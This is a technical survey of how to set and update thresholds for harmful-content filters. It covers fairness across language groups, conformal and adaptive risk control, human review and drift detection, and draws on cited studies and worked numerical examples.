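Group A on its own has a value of 0.98. Group B's value is lower even when the harmful and harmless texts are both its own, so no threshold will fix it. Group C matches A on its own texts, and its value is lower only when its harmless texts are compared with A's harmful ones, so C's scores are too high and a separate threshold will help. Borkan and colleagues show a case that none of these measures detects, in which a group's scores are more spread out but have the same averages. The operator therefore still has to check both error rates at the threshold in use.

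Over-blocking rates can also differ between groups because the groups write about different things. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of harmless small talk and 20% of harmless posts about war in each of two groups. If war makes up 10% of one group's harmless posts and 40% of the other's, and the rest are small talk, their over-blocking rates are 3.8% and 9.2%. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that such differences can even reverse a comparison, so that a group looks better off overall but does worse within a particular category. In the war example, the operator should work on how the filter handles war posts, because changing one group's threshold would also affect its small talk.

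### What equal coverage did to people's decisions

Experiments with human participants suggest that an equal guarantee can leave groups with unequal benefits. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, studied models that give a person a set of likely answers, from which the person picks one. They recruited 600 people, 200 for each of three tasks:

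- naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, with results by the pictured person's age;
- naming an occupation from a written biography, with results by gender;
- naming the emotion in a voice recording, with results by the speaker's gender.

For each task, 50 people worked without help, and 50 saw sets from a single threshold meant to include the right answer in 90% of sets. Another 50 saw sets from separate thresholds that met this target in each group, and the last 50 saw sets chosen to have a certain average size. Everyone answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones, for 30,000 responses in all.

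For each group, the researchers compared the odds of a right answer with and without the sets. They then divided the improvement for the most-helped group by the improvement for the least-helped group, so a ratio of 1 means the sets helped all groups equally.

| Task | Benefit ratio, one threshold | Benefit ratio, separate thresholds | Gap in set size, one threshold | Gap in set size, separate thresholds |
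|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.75 answers | 3.16 answers |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.71 |

Separate thresholds made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size, because sets must contain more answers to include the right one 90% of the time for a group on which the model performs worse, and a long list helps a person less than a short one. With separate thresholds, people's odds of answering correctly about photographs of older people were 0.91 times their odds without help, although this drop was not statistically significant. The researchers recommend equalizing set size, rather than coverage, across groups.

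The direction of the effect is consistent, but set size can't be the whole explanation. In the biography task, the sets with a chosen average size differed in size by only 0.01 answers between women and men, but their benefit ratio was 1.34, the highest in that task. The ratios are descriptive, and several of the group effects they are based on were not significant at the 5% level.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the same researchers, used language models in place of human participants. It again found less equal benefits with separate thresholds in all three tasks, but the models predicted the size of the effect poorly. In the voice task, separate thresholds gave one group of models' users 79% more benefit than the other, compared with 28% among people. In the biography task, separate thresholds barely changed the gap, which went from 6.9%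 to 8.1%. Across five methods and four tasks, benefits were more equal when set sizes were more equal, but less equal when coverage was more equal. Liu and colleagues advise against setting thresholds by demographic group and suggest grouping similar answers instead.

Other replies keep some form of fairness guarantee. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats the human experiments as a reason to look beyond groups. It adjusts scores so that a person's prediction set depends less on a protected attribute, such as gender. Gao and colleagues, who include some of the original researchers, keep the coverage guarantee for each group and adjust the scores to reduce gaps within finer categories, such as between women and men in the same occupation.

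Unlike in these experiments, nobody chooses from a set when a filter blocks text automatically. Any threat the filter misses gets through, so equal miss rates equalise an outcome that matters in itself. In the experiments, coverage mattered only through how people used the sets, and ratios such as 1.51 don't measure how much harm a filter would cause.

The mechanism does carry over to groups like B. Lowering a filter's threshold corresponds to enlarging a prediction set, and the group that the model handles worst loses more harmless text as a result. With one threshold, groups A and B both lose 8.8% of their harmless text, while separate thresholds raise B's loss to 56%. For group C, separate thresholds have the opposite effect and close the gap. The experiments may apply more directly when human moderators make the final decision, but moderators usually see a score or a flag, which might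 influence them differently from a list of answers.

### Whether miss rates should be equal

An equal miss target gives speakers of every language the same protection, whatever the mix of languages in the filter's training data. It is also easy to state and check. Without one, speakers of the languages with the least training data will often get the least protection.

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue that equalizing error rates can harm every group. They use the example of diabetes screening, which they assume is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. If that threshold is used for everyone, 1.7% of White patients with diabetes go unscreened, compared with less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Thresholds of 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients would make both rates 0.7%. But some low-risk White patients would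 then have tests they don't need, and some higher-risk Asian patients would miss tests that would help them.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that a group's error rate depends on both the threshold and how risk varies within the group, so unequal error rates don't by themselves show that anyone held the groups to different standards.

The objection applies to filters too. Suppose 2% of texts are harmful in both group A and group B. If each group has its own threshold, set so that the filter misses 5% of harmful texts, a text exactly at A's threshold has a 1.3% chance of being harmful and one at B's has a 0.5% chance, so the filter blocks B's texts on weaker evidence. A's threshold makes sense if missing a harmful text is 76 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, and B's only if it is 188 times as bad. If the operator instead blocked texts with at least a 1.3% chance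 of being harmful in both groups, B's miss rate would be 15% and its over-blocking rate 32%.

But the diabetes argument works partly because an unnecessary test and a missed diagnosis harm the same patient. A filter's errors often harm different people, since over-blocking hurts the writer and a missed threat hurts its target. Accepting a 15% miss rate in group B would spare many writers from over-blocking, but it would expose people who already get poor protection to more harmful text. The size of this trade-off can be calculated, but the calculation doesn't establish whether it is fair.

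Another objection is that separate thresholds treat users differently because of their group. The filter can block one person's text and allow another person's text with the same score. This is more troubling for age or dialect than for language, because a teenager and an adult can send exactly the same message.

But equal scores don't always mean equal risk. A score of 1.4 is close to the average for harmless text in group C and for harmful text in group B. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues similarly argue against ignoring group membership. In their data, a model that didn't know patients' race left out nearly 14% of Asian patients who would have benefited from screening, and recommended it for about 9% of White patients who would not. Their reasoning supports a separate threshold for group C, whose scores are too high, but counts against one that equalises misses in group B.

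### Stricter targets for graver harms

An operator can accept more over-blocking to stop bomb-making instructions than to stop an insult. With the score distributions of the three-group model, the filter would block these amounts of harmless text at different miss targets.

| Miss target | Over-blocking in A and C | Over-blocking in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 80% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 56% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 41% |
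| 20% | 1.5% | 26% |

If the operator sets a looser miss-rate target for mild harms and keeps the strict target for grave ones, the filter blocks much less of every group's text. This requires a separate score for each kind of harm, and somebody has to decide which harms are grave.

After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the score at which its classifier removed graphic content originating in Israel and Gaza, according to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision. The board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, found that this made misses less likely and wrongful removals more likely. The system removed a video showing dead and injured people, including children, in the aftermath of a strike on or near the hospital, and automatically rejected the user's appeal. The board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but it rejected erring towards removal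 when graphic content raises awareness of possible war crimes.

The Middle East Institute reports that Meta lowered the certainty its system needed to act on hostile Instagram comments from 80% to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone. A fixed miss-rate target would not have required lower thresholds, because the miss rate stays the same when there are more harmful posts of the same kind. A rule based on the probability of harm could have required them, because a borderline post is more likely to be harmful when harmful posts are common.

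### A cap on over-blocking

The conformal rule can also limit over-blocking if the operator calibrates on harmless texts and counts scores from the top instead of the bottom. Capping over-blocking at 5% requires only 19 harmless texts from each group, so it is practical for groups too small for a miss-rate guarantee.

Capping the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks does not limit the share of harmful texts it misses. With a 5% cap, the filter would miss 56% of harmful texts in group B. One threshold can keep both error rates at 5% only if the group's average scores for harmful and harmless texts are at least 3.29 standard deviations apart, and they are closer than that in all three groups.

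Filters with similar F1 scores can catch very different shares of harmful requests when the share of safe requests they may flag is capped. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which presents a guard trained to produce usable scores, compares it with a DeepSeek model that has nearly the same F1 on harmful requests, 88.5% against 88.8%. When at most 5% of safe requests may be flagged, the guard catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and the DeepSeek model catches 46.6%. Filters that do worse under the cap tend to give scores near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to meet the cap also lets many harmful requests through.

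*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and misses on emails. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, conformal calibration cut the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8% but raised the miss rate from 6.2% to 12.5%.

Regulators haven't settled on a numerical limit for how much harmless text a filter may block. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, proposed in 2025 that some platforms use automated detection with an "appropriate" balance between catching illegal content and avoiding false alarms. The lawyer Graham Smith objected in *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures* (SCL, 2025) that, without a numerical limit, similar services could reach very different decisions and users could not predict what a service would block. A numerical limit for each group would answer part of this objection, but users still would not know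 whether a particular post would get through.

Loosening filters also has risks. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a study that links the rise in threats and hate speech partly to weaker automated moderation. Meta also began promoting political content more, and the number of comments in the sample grew from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the effect of the filters alone is unclear.

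### Human review of borderline text

An operator can use two thresholds, letting through texts below the lower one, blocking those above the higher one and sending the rest to human reviewers. This can limit both kinds of automatic error even where the filter separates harmful from harmless texts poorly, but it gives reviewers more work and makes some users wait. To keep automatic misses at 5% and automatic over-blocking at 8.8%, the operator would have to send 47% of group B's texts to review and none of A's or C's.

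Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) found a similar imbalance in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*. They trained a hate-speech detector on English and chose two thresholds on English examples, aiming to let through at most 5% of hateful texts and flag at most 10% of non-hateful texts. They ran it on 3,017 texts in English, in a machine-generated mix of Tamil and English, and in Tamil.

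| Version | Hateful texts let through | Other texts flagged | All texts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil–English mix | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

Tamil has the lowest miss rate, but the system sends nearly two thirds of Tamil texts to review. Only 0.9% of hateful Tamil texts get through, against a limit of 5%, so with separate thresholds for each language, the operator could raise the lower threshold for Tamil and review fewer texts. These figures leave out reviewers' mistakes, which may be more common in languages with few trained moderators.

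The right amount of human review also depends on the harm. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* recommends more review when a service sets its image-matching tool to catch as many abusive images as possible, because that setting produces more false alarms. It allows less review when the tool is reliable and waiting for a reviewer would leave a severely harmful image online for longer.

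## Updating thresholds while the filter runs

A fixed threshold can go out of date when users, attackers or the filter's model change. Adaptive risk control (ARC) instead moves the threshold after every labelled harmful text, so that the average miss rate over time approaches the target. It doesn't require exchangeability, but somebody has to find the harmful texts that the filter missed.

### One miss offsets nineteen catches

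Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the idea in 2021 for prediction sets that either contain the right answer or don't. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended it to other losses, including the false-negative rate. For a filter, the operator starts with any threshold t between 0 and 1. After each labelled harmful text, the operator replaces t with

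t − η(L − α),

where L is 1 if the filter missed the text and 0 if it caught it, α is the target miss rate and η is the step size. Harmless texts don't move the threshold.

With a 5% target miss rate and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the threshold by 0.0475 and a catch raises it by 0.0025. If the threshold is 0.43 and the filter misses a threat, the threshold drops to 0.3825 and takes 19 catches to return to 0.43.

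### Why the average approaches the target

Adding up the updates over T labelled harmful texts cancels all the thresholds in between and leaves

first threshold − last threshold = η × (number of misses − αT).

Dividing both sides by ηT gives the gap between the average miss rate and the target:

average miss rate − α = (first threshold − last threshold) ÷ (ηT).

The threshold can't wander far. Once it is at or below 0, the filter blocks everything, so the next harmful text is a catch and the threshold rises. Once it is above 1, the filter blocks nothing, so the next harmful text is a miss and the threshold falls. With these settings it always stays between −0.0475 and 1.0025. The first and last thresholds therefore differ by at most 1 + η, and the average miss rate is within

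(1 + η) ÷ (ηT)

of the target. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, state this bound for scores in any fixed range. (The main text of Feldman and colleagues gives a smaller constant that leaves out the division by the step size.) For a step of 0.05, the bound is 21/T, so getting the average within one percentage point of the target takes 2,100 labelled harmful texts. If 2% of texts are harmful, annotators have to read about 105,000 texts to find them.

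Nothing in this argument is random, so the bound has no confidence level and can't fail because of an unlucky calibration set. It holds even if an attacker picks every text after seeing the threshold. It also holds if the filter's model changes, though the filter makes a burst of errors before ARC adjusts the threshold to the new score scale.

If the data are stable, ordinary calibration needs far fewer labels. With 999 exchangeable harmful examples, the expected miss rate at a fixed threshold is within 0.1 percentage points of 5%.

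### A copy for each group

The operator can protect separate groups by running one copy of ARC for each group and updating it only on that group's harmful texts. Each group g then has its own bound of 21/T_g, where T_g is the number of labelled harmful texts from the group. All the bounds hold at once, even for 20 groups, without the correction that high-probability guarantees need.

Small groups take much longer to reach a useful bound. The table shows how many harmful texts the whole service must receive before a group's average is guaranteed to be within one point of the target. The times assume that the invented service receives 2,000 harmful texts a month.

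| Group's share of harmful texts | Every harmful text labelled | Time | 1% of texts audited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,100 | 1 month | 210,000 | 9 years |
| 5% | 42,000 | 21 months | 4.2 million | 175 years |
| 1% | 210,000 | 9 years | 21 million | 875 years |

A very large platform might receive 21 million harmful texts in a reasonable time, but a small service never will. With audits, the bound also covers only the audited texts. If these are a random sample, the miss rate on all the group's texts will be close to the miss rate on the audited ones.

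When groups overlap, the operator can keep a separate ARC threshold for each group and again apply the lowest (strictest) one among a text's groups. After a label arrives, the operator updates the threshold for each of the text's groups according to whether that threshold alone would have missed the text. Each group's miss rate is then at most 5% plus 21/T_g, though it may be much lower.

Other methods aim to keep the miss rate of each overlapping group close to its target, neither far above nor far below it. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) generalises ARC's predecessor to many groups. Groups can be defined more freely than in ordinary calibration. They may depend on past events, such as "users whose last three texts the filter blocked", but not on the threshold chosen for the current text.

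Bharti, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free and Group Conditional Online Conformal Prediction*, remove the need to choose a step size. Their method, POGO, adds up one adjustment for each group a text belongs to, as the regression methods do. It learns each adjustment by placing imaginary bets on the group's errors, and the amounts it bets determine the adjustment. If k groups have scores between 0 and 1, the gap for a group is at most

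(U + √(2T_g α(1 − α)U)) ÷ T_g,

where U grows with the logarithms of k and of the total number of texts. Suppose there are 20 groups and one of them sends 1% of the harmful texts. After 2,100 labelled harmful texts from that group, this bound is 4.2 points, compared with one point for a separate copy of ARC. Getting it down to one point takes about 30,000. The operator also has to include everybody as an extra group, because a text in none of the named groups would otherwise get no adjustment at all. For a filter, that would mean letting almost anything through.

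### Bad stretches within a good average

ARC bounds the average miss rate over texts the filter has already handled, not the chance that it misses the next one. With a step of 0.05, any run of n labelled harmful texts can include up to 0.05n + 21 misses. The filter could therefore miss 26 of 100 harmful texts from one group, or 22 in a row, without violating the guarantee. Swahili speakers in the invented service send about 100 harmful texts a month, so all 26 misses could fall in one month. An operator would need a separate alarm to detect such a month while it is happening.

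Attackers can also create such stretches. Suppose an attacker sends 190 blatant threats. The filter catches them all and reviewers label each one, which raises the threshold by 0.475. The attacker can then send ten carefully worded threats that score just below the new threshold. The filter misses all ten, but the average miss rate for the 200 texts is exactly 5%.

A cap on the threshold limits this attack. The operator can calibrate a threshold in the usual way, say 0.43, and never let ARC go above it. A cap can only lower thresholds, so the upper limit on misses still holds, and it tightens from 26 to 14 in any 100 labelled harmful texts. The filter may block more harmless text than a 5% miss rate requires, because ARC cannot raise the threshold above the cap.

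### The cost of constant correction

A larger step makes ARC react faster but the threshold less steady. The last column of the table shows the standard deviation of the true miss rate around the 5% target when traffic is stable and the scores of harmful texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Step | Harmful texts for an average within 1 point | Misses in a row to lower the threshold by 0.1 | Swing in the true miss rate |
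|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,100 | 3 | 3.4 points |
| 0.01 | 10,100 | 11 | 1.5 points |
| 0.005 | 20,100 | 22 | 1.1 points |

With a step of 0.05, the miss rate varies about as much as it would between fixed thresholds calibrated on 40 harmful examples. More data doesn't reduce this variation, because later labels move the threshold as much as earlier ones.

Gui and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable for any method that controls the average so tightly. Even with a perfect threshold, the number of misses varies by chance. Over 210,000 harmful texts at a true 5% miss rate, its standard deviation is about 100. ARC always keeps the count within 21 of its target, which it can do only by moving away from the right threshold to offset the chance variation.

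They find that an operator can require the gap between the average miss rate and the target to shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of harmful texts, and still do about as well on stable data as ordinary calibration, up to a constant factor. Requiring the gap to shrink at a faster power of T makes the method depart from the ideal threshold more often. Their algorithm uses the ordinary conformal threshold, calibrated on all past examples, and overrides it only when the running count of misses is about to break the limit. If the limit on the gap is 1/√T, getting within one percentage point of the target takes 10,000 harmful texts, about five times as many as ARC with a step of 0.05. On stable data the override would rarely be necessary, because the limit is more than four standard deviations from the expected count of misses.

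ARC can also use steps that shrink over time, such as 1/√t for the t-th text. This makes the threshold steadier, but Gui and colleagues show that ARC still accumulates more error on stable data than their method does. The bound with these steps is 2/√T, which takes 40,000 texts to reach one percentage point. Small steps also make the filter slow to adapt. After 10,000 texts the step is 0.01, so if attackers change their wording, the filter needs about 11 misses in a row to lower its threshold by 0.1.

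The effect of a threshold update also depends on how the scores are distributed. If a filter gives nearly all harmful texts scores above 0.95, a single move of 0.0475 could change the miss rate from almost 100% to almost zero. Feldman and colleagues let the operator update one number and convert it into the working threshold with a separate function. The operator could choose a function that makes the moves smaller where harmful scores are bunched together.

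### When nobody finds the misses

ARC assumes that its labels are complete or representative. If reviewers check only the texts that the filter blocks, every harmful text they label is a catch, and each catch raises the threshold. A threshold that starts at 0.43 would pass 1 after 229 catches, and the filter would then block nothing.

Finding some of the misses isn't enough. Suppose reviewers label every harmful text that the filter blocks but only a fifth of those it lets through. ARC settles where one in 20 labelled texts is a miss, so the operator's records would show a miss rate of 5% when the true rate is about 21%.

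Random audits solve this problem if every harmful text has a known chance of selection, whether or not the filter blocked it. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, describe an update that divides each move by the probability p of seeing that label. A text with a 1% chance of selection then moves the threshold 100 times as far. The expected miss rate, averaged over which texts the audits happen to select, is within

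(1 + η/p) ÷ (ηT)

of the target, where T now counts all harmful texts, labelled or not. If p varies, the smallest value determines the bound.

With a step of 0.05 and a 1% audit, one audited miss would lower the threshold by 4.75, far below zero, and the filter would block everything until the threshold rose back above zero. To keep the drop after each audited miss at 0.0475, the operator has to reduce the step to 0.0005. The bound is then 2,100/T, so lowering it to one percentage point again takes 210,000 harmful texts. Dividing by p corrects the bias but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

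Wang and colleagues also present a version that uses prior knowledge about the scores and still bounds the long-run error rate. They tested it on locating devices inside three buildings, with labels for 50%, 30% and 10% of the cases. The error rate approached its 10% target over 2,400 cases.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) presents a method that learns from one-sided feedback, but a filter operator who used it would still need audits. The method assumes that the system sees the true label only when its prediction set contained it, so a missing label reveals an error. When a filter lets a text through and the operator gets no further feedback, the text could be harmful or harmless.

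In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) assume even less. For each input, their system either makes a decision that nobody checks or asks for the label instead. This resembles a filter that handles most texts itself and sends a random few to human reviewers. The system keeps a running estimate of how well each candidate threshold would have done on the labelled inputs, and chooses thresholds at random, favouring the better ones. Over T inputs, it asks for a fraction 1/T^(1/3) of the labels on average, and its expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most a constant divided by T^(1/3).

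The test used safety prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset of ordinary prompts and adversarial rewrites. A small classifier assigned each prompt a set of labels from 14 options, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. The rewrites reduced its accuracy from 79% to 59%. With labels for about 5% of prompts, the method needed only somewhat larger sets than an ARC-type method that used every label. On the rewrites, with 64 candidate thresholds, the sets contained the right label 72% of the time and averaged three labels.

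The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With 32 candidate thresholds and 8,584 prompts, it allows coverage to fall up to 23 points below the chosen level, and reducing that to one point would take about 105 million prompts. The test also measured correct labels across safe and harmful prompts combined, so a good result on safe prompts could hide misses on harmful ones. The proof assumes the stream of inputs is fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers who change their wording after the filter blocks them.

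### Localized ARC

With separate copies of ARC, a miss in one dialect doesn't affect the threshold for a closely related dialect. Zecchin and Simeone (2024), in *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, replace the groups with a measure of similarity. Each labelled example changes the threshold for all inputs, with a further change for inputs similar to it.

Written for a filter, the threshold for a text x is

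c + f(x),

where c is the same for all texts and f(x) is a local adjustment. After a labelled harmful text x_t, the operator updates both parts:

c becomes c − η(L − α),

f(x) becomes (1 − λη)f(x) − η(L − α)k(x_t, x).

The kernel k measures how similar two texts are. Zecchin and Simeone mostly use

k(x, x′) = κ exp(−‖x − x′‖² ÷ l),

where x and x′ stand for lists of numbers that describe the two inputs. The height κ is the kernel's value for identical inputs, and the length scale l determines how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. The small number λ makes old local adjustments fade. If κ is 0, the local part disappears and the method becomes ordinary ARC.

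With κ = 1, a 5% target and a step of 0.05, a missed text lowers the threshold by 0.095 for identical texts, by about 0.071 for texts with a similarity of one half, and by 0.0475 for unrelated ones. To calculate f(x), the system must store every labelled harmful text and compare each new text with all of them. In a version with limited memory, keeping the latest 1,500 examples worked almost as well as keeping them all, while keeping 500 gave results closer to ordinary ARC.

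### What its two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 covers independent examples from one unchanging population, so it doesn't apply to drift. It concerns the average of all the threshold functions used so far, rather than the latest one, and holds in the limit of endless data. For a group, one chooses a smooth weighting w that is close to 1 for the group's texts and close to 0 for others. The group's average loss is then at most

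α + κB‖f_w‖ ÷ E[w],

where B is the largest possible loss, ‖f_w‖ measures how sharply the weighting varies and E[w] is roughly the group's share of the texts.

The second term grows as the group's share of the harmful texts shrinks. With κ = 1, any weighting that goes from 0 outside a group to 1 inside it has ‖f_w‖ of at least 0.7. For misses, where B is 1, the term is therefore at least 14 for a group with a 5% share and at least 70 for a group with a 1% share. A miss rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no usable limit for either group.

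Theorem 2 makes no assumption about where the data come from. With steps of η₁/√t, the average loss over T examples is within

(1/√T) × (S/η₁ + 4B√(ρκD)/(η₁λ) + 2B(2κ + 1)) + κB

of the target. Here S is the highest possible score, ρ limits how steep the kernel is and D limits the size of the inputs. The first part shrinks with more data but the last term, κB, never does. In the experiments κ is 1, and for misses B is 1, so the theorem only guarantees that the miss rate is within 100 points of the target. The version published at the NeurIPS conference still includes this term.

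The operator could reduce the remaining term to one point by setting κ to 0.01. But a miss would then lower the threshold for identical texts by only 1% more than for unrelated ones, so the method would adapt to a group very slowly.

A filter doesn't actually need the extra term. The update for c is the same as ARC's, so the same cancellation works for c alone. The local adjustment always stays within a range of width κ/λ, because old adjustments fade. If c rises far enough, the filter therefore lets everything through and c has to fall, and if c falls far enough, the filter blocks everything and c has to rise. With a constant step, the average miss rate is then within

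(1 + κ/λ + η) ÷ (ηT)

of the target, which does shrink to zero.

Zecchin and Simeone describe a trade-off between localisation and convergence speed, and this bound shows how large it can be. Suppose there are two groups, with texts treated as identical within a group and unrelated across groups. If the smaller group needs a threshold 0.4 lower, the local adjustments must settle at about −0.2 for that group and +0.2 for the other. But adjustments fade, so only a continuing excess of misses in the smaller group can keep its threshold down. On stable data, this excess is 0.2λ divided by the product of κ and the group's share. The results below use κ = 1 and a step of 0.05.

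| λ | Excess misses, group with 5% of harmful texts | Excess misses, group with 1% | Harmful texts for an overall average within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.04 points | 0.2 points | 20 million |
| 0.001 | 0.4 points | 2 points | 2 million |
| 0.01 | 4 points | 20 points | 202,000 |

Zecchin and Simeone use a λ of 0.0001, which helps explain why their method can work well for small groups in practice even though Theorem 1 guarantees so little. The drawback is that the worst-case bound on the overall average tightens very slowly, taking far more texts than the 2,100 that ordinary ARC needs.

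### Tests on tumours and radio beams

The clearest evidence for Localized ARC comes from medical images. Zecchin and Simeone used Localized ARC and ordinary ARC to calibrate a model that marks tumours, with a stream of 2,098 images from five collections and a target of missing 10% of tumour pixels. They then tested the model on 50 other images from each collection and averaged the results over ten trials. Both methods reached the target over the stream, but on the test images ordinary ARC's miss rate ranged from 8% for one collection to 32% for another. Localized ARC made the rates much more even and brought the overall rate closer to 10%. It marked larger areas in the most difficult collection and areas of about the same size in collections that already had good results.

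Another test compared localized ARC with ordinary ARC and with Mondrian ARC, which runs a separate copy of ARC for each group. A simulated transmitter chose which of 11 radio beams to try for a receiver at a known location, and the loss was the share of signal quality given up by not trying all the beams. Mondrian ARC used two groups, locations near the transmitter and locations far from it. After 25,000 steps, all the methods met the long-run target. Localized ARC tried fewer beams and gave satisfactory signal quality across the whole area, while ordinary ARC and Mondrian ARC served some places much better than others.

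This comparison is weak evidence of how Mondrian ARC would perform with well-chosen groups, because signal quality depends on buildings as well as distance, and two zones can't capture that. An operator who sets one threshold for all African languages would have a similar problem.

Neither experiment involved a text filter. Location is an easy measure of similarity because nearby receivers usually have similar signals. Similarity between texts is harder to measure, because a language model may represent a threat and a joke about a threat as similar, or may do the same with texts from languages that the filter scores very differently. The tumour experiment also revealed the true tumour area after every image, while a filter's operator usually doesn't learn about most of its misses.

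### Later localised methods

*Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (Lai and Raskutti, 2026) keeps a window of recent examples and weights them by similarity to the new input. A filter using this method would set its threshold at a low percentile of the scores of similar harmful texts, and lower the percentile after each miss. Unlike ARC, the method can't set the threshold below the lowest score in the window. If attackers keep finding wordings that score lower than any recent example, the filter keeps missing them even at its strictest setting. The long-run guarantee therefore holds only if the method hits this limit rarely enough, which the operator has to check.

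Choosing the neighbourhood's width is as hard here as with a fixed calibration set. Lai and Raskutti run several widths side by side and pick among them at random, favouring those that give small prediction sets without too many errors. To bound the excess errors, they assume that some fixed mix of the widths meets the error limit at every step. A filter could satisfy this assumption by including an option that blocks everything. With five widths, and ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bound falls to one percentage point after about 1.8 million labelled examples.

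*Learning to Localize*, a 2024 workshop paper by Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, adjusts the width as labels arrive and allows for some that never arrive. Its assumption-free guarantee covers only the overall average. Better results for particular kinds of input require the data to change in less adversarial ways.

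## Detecting drift and auditing the guarantee

ARC moves the threshold after every label. An operator who instead keeps it fixed between calibrations has to know whether the guarantee still holds when traffic changes. That depends on whether the drift changes the mix of groups or the harmful texts within a group.

### Changes between groups and within them

When each group has its own threshold, the bounds still hold if the mix of groups changes, because each bound concerns only one group's harmful texts. A single threshold lacks this protection. When Salem and colleagues changed the mix of questions, a single threshold exceeded the error limit in up to 47% of trials.

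Changes within a group can break the bound. Suppose a filter misses 2% of blunt threats in Swahili and 20% of veiled ones. If a sixth of the threats are veiled, the overall miss rate is 5%. If half are veiled, it is 11%, even though neither kind has become harder to catch. With separately calibrated thresholds for blunt and veiled threats, the bound would still hold when their proportions changed. But the operator would need enough examples of both, and the filter would have to tell them apart. New slang and new topics are a worse problem, because the calibration set contains no examples of them.

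If the operator replaces the model behind the filter, the labelled texts stay valid and only their scores are out of date. The operator can rescore the texts and compute a new threshold without buying more labels, as long as the new model did not train on those texts. If the operator instead replaces the chatbot whose answers the filter checks, the answers change and the old examples no longer represent them.

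Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, trained a toxicity classifier on embeddings of comments from news sites, then added noise to the embeddings to simulate an update. Embeddings are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. The chance that the classifier scored a toxic comment above a non-toxic one fell from about 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who watched confidence alone could have missed the collapse.

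Real updates may do less damage than the random noise the researchers added. They describe that noise as a turn of about one degree, but their formula adds it separately to each of roughly 900 numbers, which makes the turn about 30 degrees. Their advice to test the filter on labelled texts after every model update is sound either way.

Drift is hardest to handle when users adapt to the filter, because a calibration set collected beforehand cannot represent the texts they write in response to its threshold.

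### How far the miss rate can rise

The total variation distance between two populations of texts is the most that the probability of any event differs between them. If 10% of today's harmful texts are of a new kind and the rest are distributed like the old ones, the distance between the old and current populations is 0.1.

"The filter misses this text" is one such event. For a fixed threshold, the miss rate can therefore rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and the new harmful texts:

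new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + distance.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, prove the same limit for any loss between 0 and 1.

Suppose the old miss rate was 5% and the filter misses every text of the new kind. The miss rate becomes

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%,

just under the limit of 15%. It would reach 15% only if the new texts replaced texts that the filter used to catch.

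The bound is a worst case, and real changes often do less harm. Rahman and colleagues gradually made the detector in their tool-call system noisier while keeping its thresholds fixed. The violation rate passed its 2% limit only when the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound would have allowed a rate of 43%.

Some published bounds are much looser. For arbitrary shifts, Angelopoulos and colleagues add the distances between the new text and every calibration example to the target miss rate. With 100 examples at a distance of 0.1 each, the distances sum to 10, so a 5% target becomes a limit of 1,005%. This limit is useless because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

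The distance is also hard to measure. An operator with enough fresh harmful texts to estimate it could instead count how many the filter misses. The bound is more useful for planning. For example, an operator who believes new kinds of harm will make up at most 3% of a group's harmful texts before the next calibration can expect a 5% miss rate to stay below 8%.

### Why alarms can stay silent

Monitoring all of a group's traffic needs no labels but reveals little about misses. If 2% of the texts are harmful and a tenth of those are of a new kind, only 0.2% of the traffic has changed.

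Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, tested a monitor that compares how often short sequences of characters occur in old and new comments, and set its alarm to go off at a distance of 0.30. News-site comments from 2017 were at a distance of only 0.08 from earlier comments, so the alarm did not go off. But the share of comments attacking people's identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic and missed had risen by 1.2 points.

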